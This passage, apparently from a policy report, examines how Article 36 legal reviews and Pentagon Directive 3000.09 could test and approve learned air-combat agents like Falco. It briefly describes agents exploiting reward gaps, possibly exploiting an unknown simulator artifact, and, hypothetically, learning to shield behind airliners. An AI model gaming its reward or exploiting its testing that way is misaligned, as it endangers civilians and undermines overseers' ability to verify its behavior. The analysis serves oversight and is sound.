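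A state whose agent strays into neutral airspace is therefore normally responsible, even if the crossing surprised everyone. It could plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it impossible to obey the rule. That excuse covers an aircraft that a storm blows off course, but not a state that took on the risk of the event. A state that sends an agent with no knowledge of borders to fight near one has arguably taken on that risk.

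For stray rounds, however, unforeseen harm can mean that there was no violation. If no reasonable commander would have expected excessive harm, and everyone took the feasible precautions, the attack was lawful and the state owes no compensation under IHL, however many civilians died. The same applies when a human pilot's gun malfunctions. But a state has far more control over how much it learns about an agent, so the rule seems to reward a state for not investigating its agent too closely.

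An unforeseen maneuver matters in law mainly because of the duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on cost, and simulated fights cost little. An air force that could have run a million of them with a town on the map, but ran none, would have trouble showing that it took all feasible precautions. The excuse that a maneuver was unforeseen also tends to work only once, because after an agent has fired into one town, its commanders can expect the same from every aircraft that flies with that policy.

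## How could a legal review examine a learned air-combat agent?

An air force has to run simulated fights to find out how often an agent fires toward a town, and it has to do so before any commander receives the agent. The obvious time is during a legal weapons review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Falco flew only in a simulator and so never needed a review, but enough is public about it to show what a reviewer could have learned.

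### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party to carry out this examination when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The duty therefore begins well before the weapon is finished, and it covers weapons bought from foreign companies as well as a state's own designs. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the review is about normal or expected use, so states don't have to foresee every possible misuse.

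That allowance is less helpful for a learned agent than for a rifle. A soldier who shoots a prisoner has misused the rifle. But if an agent fires toward a town in one fight out of 200 while its user follows every instruction, that is part of the agent's normal behavior, and the reviewer has to deal with it.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own rules since 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Under the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, reviewers are to ask whether a weapon's intended use would cause unnecessary suffering, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a specific rule bans it. They may also recommend training or rules of engagement. An ordinary aircraft gun passes all three tests no matter who is flying, so a review limited to those tests would barely examine Falco's tactics.

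Few other states describe their reviews in public. In *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016), Britain's Ministry of Defence explains that military lawyers advise at several milestones, from early in a project until the weapon enters service. Australia told UN experts in 2019 that its reviews are one layer in a "system of control" that runs from design to evaluation after an operation. Sweden, which also began reviewing weapons in 1974, gives the job to a delegation that includes legal, military, medical and technical experts.

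The British timing suits a learned agent. If a lawyer had asked for a town on the simulator's map when Heron restarted Falco's training in early 2020, the request could have influenced what the agent learned. By August, the lawyer could only have approved the agent, rejected it or restricted its use.

### The aircraft, the policy or the tactic?

Lawyers usually know what to examine when they review a missile, but for a learned agent it could be the aircraft, the policy or the tactic.

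The simplest choice is to review the aircraft, because it carries the gun and air forces already have procedures for approving it. But a 2011 Air Force instruction on legal reviews, since replaced, excluded launch platforms such as aircraft from its definition of a weapon. A review of the X-62A's airframe would also reveal little about its agents, since engineers could swap them in minutes.

The policy is a better choice because it determines how the aircraft fights, even though it is only a list of numbers that can't hurt anyone until someone connects it to a jet and a gun. Falco didn't decide when to fire, but on a real jet the policy would determine where the nose points during a burst, and therefore where the rounds go.

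Reviewing the policy by itself isn't enough either. PHANG-MAN sometimes won or lost the same fight depending on the type of processor it ran on, and agents trained with a safety filter may rely on it. So it makes most sense to review the policy together with the processor, sensors, filter, gun and supervisor's instructions that would be used with it in war.

The tactic might count as a "method of warfare". The Protocol doesn't define the term, but the *Law of War Manual* uses it for how warfare is conducted, and a head-on gun attack is a way of using a gun. If an air force wrote the attack into its doctrine, lawyers could reasonably call it a method. An agent makes the attack even more systematic than doctrine does, because every aircraft with the same policy will tend to fight the same way.

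The main argument against reviewing tactics is that Article 36 applies to methods a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts, and nobody at Heron chose the head-on attack. Pilots also already knew the attack, and no lawyer reviews the maneuvers they improvise.

The argument that nobody chose the agent's tactics gets weaker once people have watched it fight. Heron knew its agent attacked head-on when it entered the agent in the final. An air force that reads such test results and then fields the agent has arguably adopted its tactics.

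Still, reviewing every maneuver would be impossible, and most maneuvers make no legal difference. A reviewer could treat tactics as evidence of what the whole system normally does, and examine a tactic separately only if it changes who might get hurt or takes advantage of someone's legal protection. For example, suppose an agent trains against opponents that hold their fire whenever an airliner is behind their target. The agent might learn to fly in front of airliners. The Protocol prohibits using civilians as shields, so a state that knew about this tactic and fielded the agent anyway would have a serious legal problem, even though nobody programmed the tactic.

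### What the Pentagon requires

The Pentagon deals with learned behavior mainly through its policy on autonomy rather than its legal reviews. It issued that policy, Directive 3000.09 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*), in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. An official quoted by DoD ManTech called the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds have to undergo realistic testing to show that they work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" using realistic countermeasures. The tests also have to look for unanticipated emergent behavior. A system has to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator for input.

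These questions about Falco are more useful than asking whether its gun is indiscriminate. But the directive doesn't specify how strong the adaptive adversary has to be or how many fights to run. Testers might use scripted enemies, a human pilot with five attempts, or an adversary that trains for weeks against a frozen copy of the agent. The experiments with Go programs suggest that the last option is much more likely to find a serious weakness.

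Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must approve a system before formal development. Before fielding, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

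An agent that fought only the aircraft its pilot had chosen would probably count as semi-autonomous, so it would need testing but not the senior review. Some supervised defensive systems are also exempt from that review. Soon after the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense reported that apparently no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Either none had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers.

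In Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Congress has since required notification of waivers and added legal reviews to an existing provision on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The directive may soon become weaker. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the secretary of defense, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, so parts of the 2023 procedure may already be out of date.

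The definitions of autonomous weapons are also in dispute. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing ones rather than replacing them. Whether a dogfighting agent needs a senior review depends largely on what those definitions count as selecting a target.

### A review file for an agent like Falco

If an air force wanted to put an agent trained like Falco into an uncrewed jet with a gun, the reviewer would need a file with at least the entries below. The right-hand column shows what each entry would have contained for Falco in August 2020.

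| Entry | What the reviewer needs | Falco in August 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | The exact network, software and processor | Settings fixed throughout the final |
| Reward | Every term, its weight, and what the reward ignores | Mainly nose angle and distance, with no apparent cost for a collision |
| Simulator gaps | Known differences from real combat | No bullets in flight, debris, towns, borders or bystanders |
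| Opponent pool | Who the agent trained and tested against | 102 league agents, other teams' agents and Banger |
| Breach rates | Violations of each limit, with confidence bounds | Measurable for the hard deck and near misses, but not for civilian harm |
| Enforced limits | Limits that separate software imposes | No minimum distance, and a hard deck that ended the fight but didn't prevent a dive |
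| Permitted missions | Places, targets and supervision that the tests cover | Simulated one-on-one gunfights |
| Review triggers | Changes that end the approval | None needed for a contest |

The reward entry would at least have suggested the head-on attack, even to a reviewer who wasn't an engineer, but the list of simulator gaps matters more legally. That list would have shown that Falco's 5-0 win gave no evidence about stray rounds, neutral borders, surrender or parachutes. A reviewer could not have approved the agent for real combat on that record, however good its aim was.

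The breach rates would have been weak evidence even for the hard deck. Falco had 234 decided fights in the final, including the five against Banger. Even if it never went through the deck, the upper limit on its breach rate would be about 1.3 percent. Heron's agents had often hit the deck a few months earlier, so it also matters which version the figures describe.

For a real weapon, the air force would have to add the missing hazards and test again. Suppose it runs 30,000 fights over a map with a town, and the agent fires toward the town in 150 of them, a rate of 0.5 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 0.42 to 0.58). Engineers then add a geofence and a trigger block, and the agent never fires toward the town in another 30,000 fights. The upper limit on the rate is now about 0.01 percent. Over 100 fights, the chance of firing toward the town at least once drops from 39 percent to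 1 percent or less.

The reviewer should keep both results. The first shows what the agent does if the filter fails or someone turns it off in wartime, and the second shows what the air force intends to field.

Neither result accounts for an enemy who tries to cause a violation. Researchers usually train an adversary to win, but a reviewer could ask for one that is rewarded when the agent crosses a border or points its gun at an airliner. Such an adversary might lose every fight and still find weaknesses relevant to the legal review.

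The final entry would list the conditions of approval. For example, the air force might allow the agent to fight only over open sea, a set distance from borders and air routes, and only against aircraft that a pilot has chosen. Someone would also have to monitor the distress frequency and be able to stop the gun. The reviewer would approve only that use, which is consistent with Article 36's requirement to determine whether a weapon would be prohibited in "some or all circumstances".

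Even a careful file would have been incomplete in 2020. It could have listed only the known simulator gaps, and Javorsek suspected that the agents were exploiting a digital artifact nobody had identified. Nobody had flown a learned agent on an F-16 yet, so there was no flight data to check the simulator against. The file also could not have shown how an enemy would fight Falco after studying it for months.

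The review might also have overlooked PHANG-MAN's retreat at 800 feet. Its file would have listed the tenfold health that Lockheed used in training as a simulator gap, but nobody would have had much reason to investigate because PHANG-MAN won most of its test fights. The omission would be legally harmless, since breaking off an attack endangers nobody on the ground.

### Does the reviewer have to understand the network?

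The ICRC thinks reviewers, like commanders, need a weapon they can understand, predict and explain. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which comments on a UN draft from July, also supports requirements for reliability and for traceability, broadly the ability to reconstruct what the system did.

The breach rates in the file make an agent's behavior predictable in a statistical sense, and the records of versions and commands make it traceable. But nobody could use the file to explain why Falco moved its stick at a particular moment. According to an automatic United Nations transcript from September 2026, Australia pointed out that terms such as "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, which makes them difficult to write into one rule.

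A reviewer arguably needs different kinds of explanation for different legal questions. If the agent confuses an airliner with a fighter, the reviewer needs to know which sensor readings caused the mistake, because the same readings could occur again. For a turn over empty sea, it is probably enough to know that the agent stays inside its area. The ICRC's stricter standard makes more sense for choosing targets than for flying.

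### When does an approval expire?

According to the ICRC, a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. The Pentagon's directive requires retesting after changes to the system's operating state, including changes caused by learning, and a new senior review if a variant's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ enough from those of the approved system.

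The UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) used a similar test in its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025). Under the draft, states should review modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. They should also ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning.

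Each of these tests depends on knowing how much a change matters, which is hard to judge for a neural network, as PHANG-MAN's sensitivity to its processor showed. The safer approach is to retest after every change, and let the results and the type of change determine whether the lawyers have to look again. The reviewer could agree on a list like this one in advance:

| Change | Test | New legal review? |
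|---|---|---|
| Retrained network, same mission | All simulated fights | Only if a breach rate leaves the approved range |
| New processor | A sample on the jet's own computer | Only if the results differ materially |
| Looser safety filter | All simulated fights, with the filter on and off | Yes |
| Move from open sea to a coast | New fights with towns, borders and air traffic | Yes |
| Agent may choose its next opponent | New tests of target selection | Yes |
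| Harmful behavior in real use | A search for similar cases | Yes, with use suspended |
| Learning during a mission | Nobody can test the result in advance | Outside the approval |

This would help with the objection that engineers can update an agent within hours, as on the X-62A, much faster than lawyers can review it. If fights last a minute on average, 30,000 of them amount to 500 hours of flying, which 100 computers running at ten times real time could simulate in half an hour. Under a similar arrangement, the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI medical software get advance approval for specified kinds of updates, together with the tests each update has to pass.

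If a team tries many versions and submits the one that passes, that version may have passed by luck. Suppose the limit is one breach in 10,000 fights, and a version passes if it has no breaches in 30,000. A version with a true rate exactly at the limit passes about 5 percent of the time. If the team tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to test the chosen version in fights that weren't used to choose it.

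*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) compares the problem of deciding when a new review is due with the same problem for cyber weapons, which also keep changing. But programmers usually know which part of a cyber weapon they changed and can often predict the effect. After retraining an agent, they usually have to test it to find out how its behavior has changed.

### Would such reviews happen?

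Secrecy, the most common objection, doesn't prevent a review, because military lawyers can have security clearances and Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their findings. But it does prevent outsiders from checking whether a review was thorough. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has been largely unforthcoming about how it applies Directive 3000.09, and ACE officials withheld the X-62A's win ratios.

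Commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle. Heron owned its reward function, and an air force that buys only a finished network may have no right to see how the company trained it. The buyer would need a contract that includes access to the reward function, the simulator and the test records.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but only a small minority are known to have a formal procedure for reviewing weapons. The United States, Israel and Turkey, which all develop combat drones, are not parties. The draft of December 2025 encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily, but its provisions on legal reviews and testing used "should" rather than "must". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, objected that this wording only recommended reviews and testing.

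A mandatory review could still be superficial if the lawyers can't evaluate the technical evidence. Someone independent of the developer should run the simulator, though it doesn't have to be the lawyers. PHANG-MAN did well against the test opponents that Lockheed chose, but not against Falco, so a reviewer could ask a rival company to supply the opponents. The reviewer could also give part of the review to engineers, as Sweden does.

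States could also share some of the work. In *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) recommended that states exchange more information about how they review new technologies. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), offers scenarios for legal and technical analysis. Engineers could turn such scenarios into simulator settings, such as an airliner crossing a dogfight or an enemy pilot bailing out, and states could share these settings without revealing anything about their agents.

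The ICRC considers rigorous reviews essential but not sufficient. States disagree about which limits existing law imposes, so two honest reviewers could examine the same file and reach different conclusions. This is one reason the ICRC wants a treaty.

### The likely first use

A learned air-combat agent will probably enter service first on an uncrewed jet that accompanies crewed fighters. The US Air Force calls its version the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first models, and both companies flew prototypes in 2025. The Air Force planned to decide on production in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September.

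The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the airframes. It chose Shield AI, Heron's owner, to supply the software for Anduril's jet, and Collins Aerospace for General Atomics' jet. It isn't clear how much of that software is learned. But if the Air Force can switch software suppliers without changing the jet, a legal review of the jet alone would soon be out of date.

The first CCAs are meant to carry air-to-air missiles for longer-range fights, so they are unlikely to repeat Falco's gun attack. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes combat beyond visual range as the next step after mock dogfights, which AI now flies routinely. Air Force officials have said that a person will decide when to use lethal force, which would probably make the CCA a semi-autonomous system and exempt it from the senior review. A learned agent could then enter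 combat after ordinary testing and a review of its missiles, without anyone having to consider whether its tactics raise a legal question.

### The UN decision

The UN experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It covers human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. But according to a transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Delegations also disagreed about testing, and Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic" to the passage on simulations. The word matters for a dogfighting agent because a simulator without towns or bystanders can't show whether the agent endangers them.

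On November 21, the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to begin drawing up an international instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some states objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Campaigners called the decision "watered-down" because it doesn't commit states to a binding treaty. Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey didn't want the experts' work to become the basis for a binding agreement. Every decision needs consensus, so either country could block a decision.

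Even a binding treaty might not cover an agent like Falco. The definition in the December 2025 draft, like the ICRC's, would probably exclude an agent that attacks only the fighter its pilot has chosen. If the pilot instead tells the agent to attack any enemy fighter in an area, the definition probably covers it, because the draft doesn't exclude a weapon just because a person set the parameters of its target. The agent might fly the same head-on attack in both cases.
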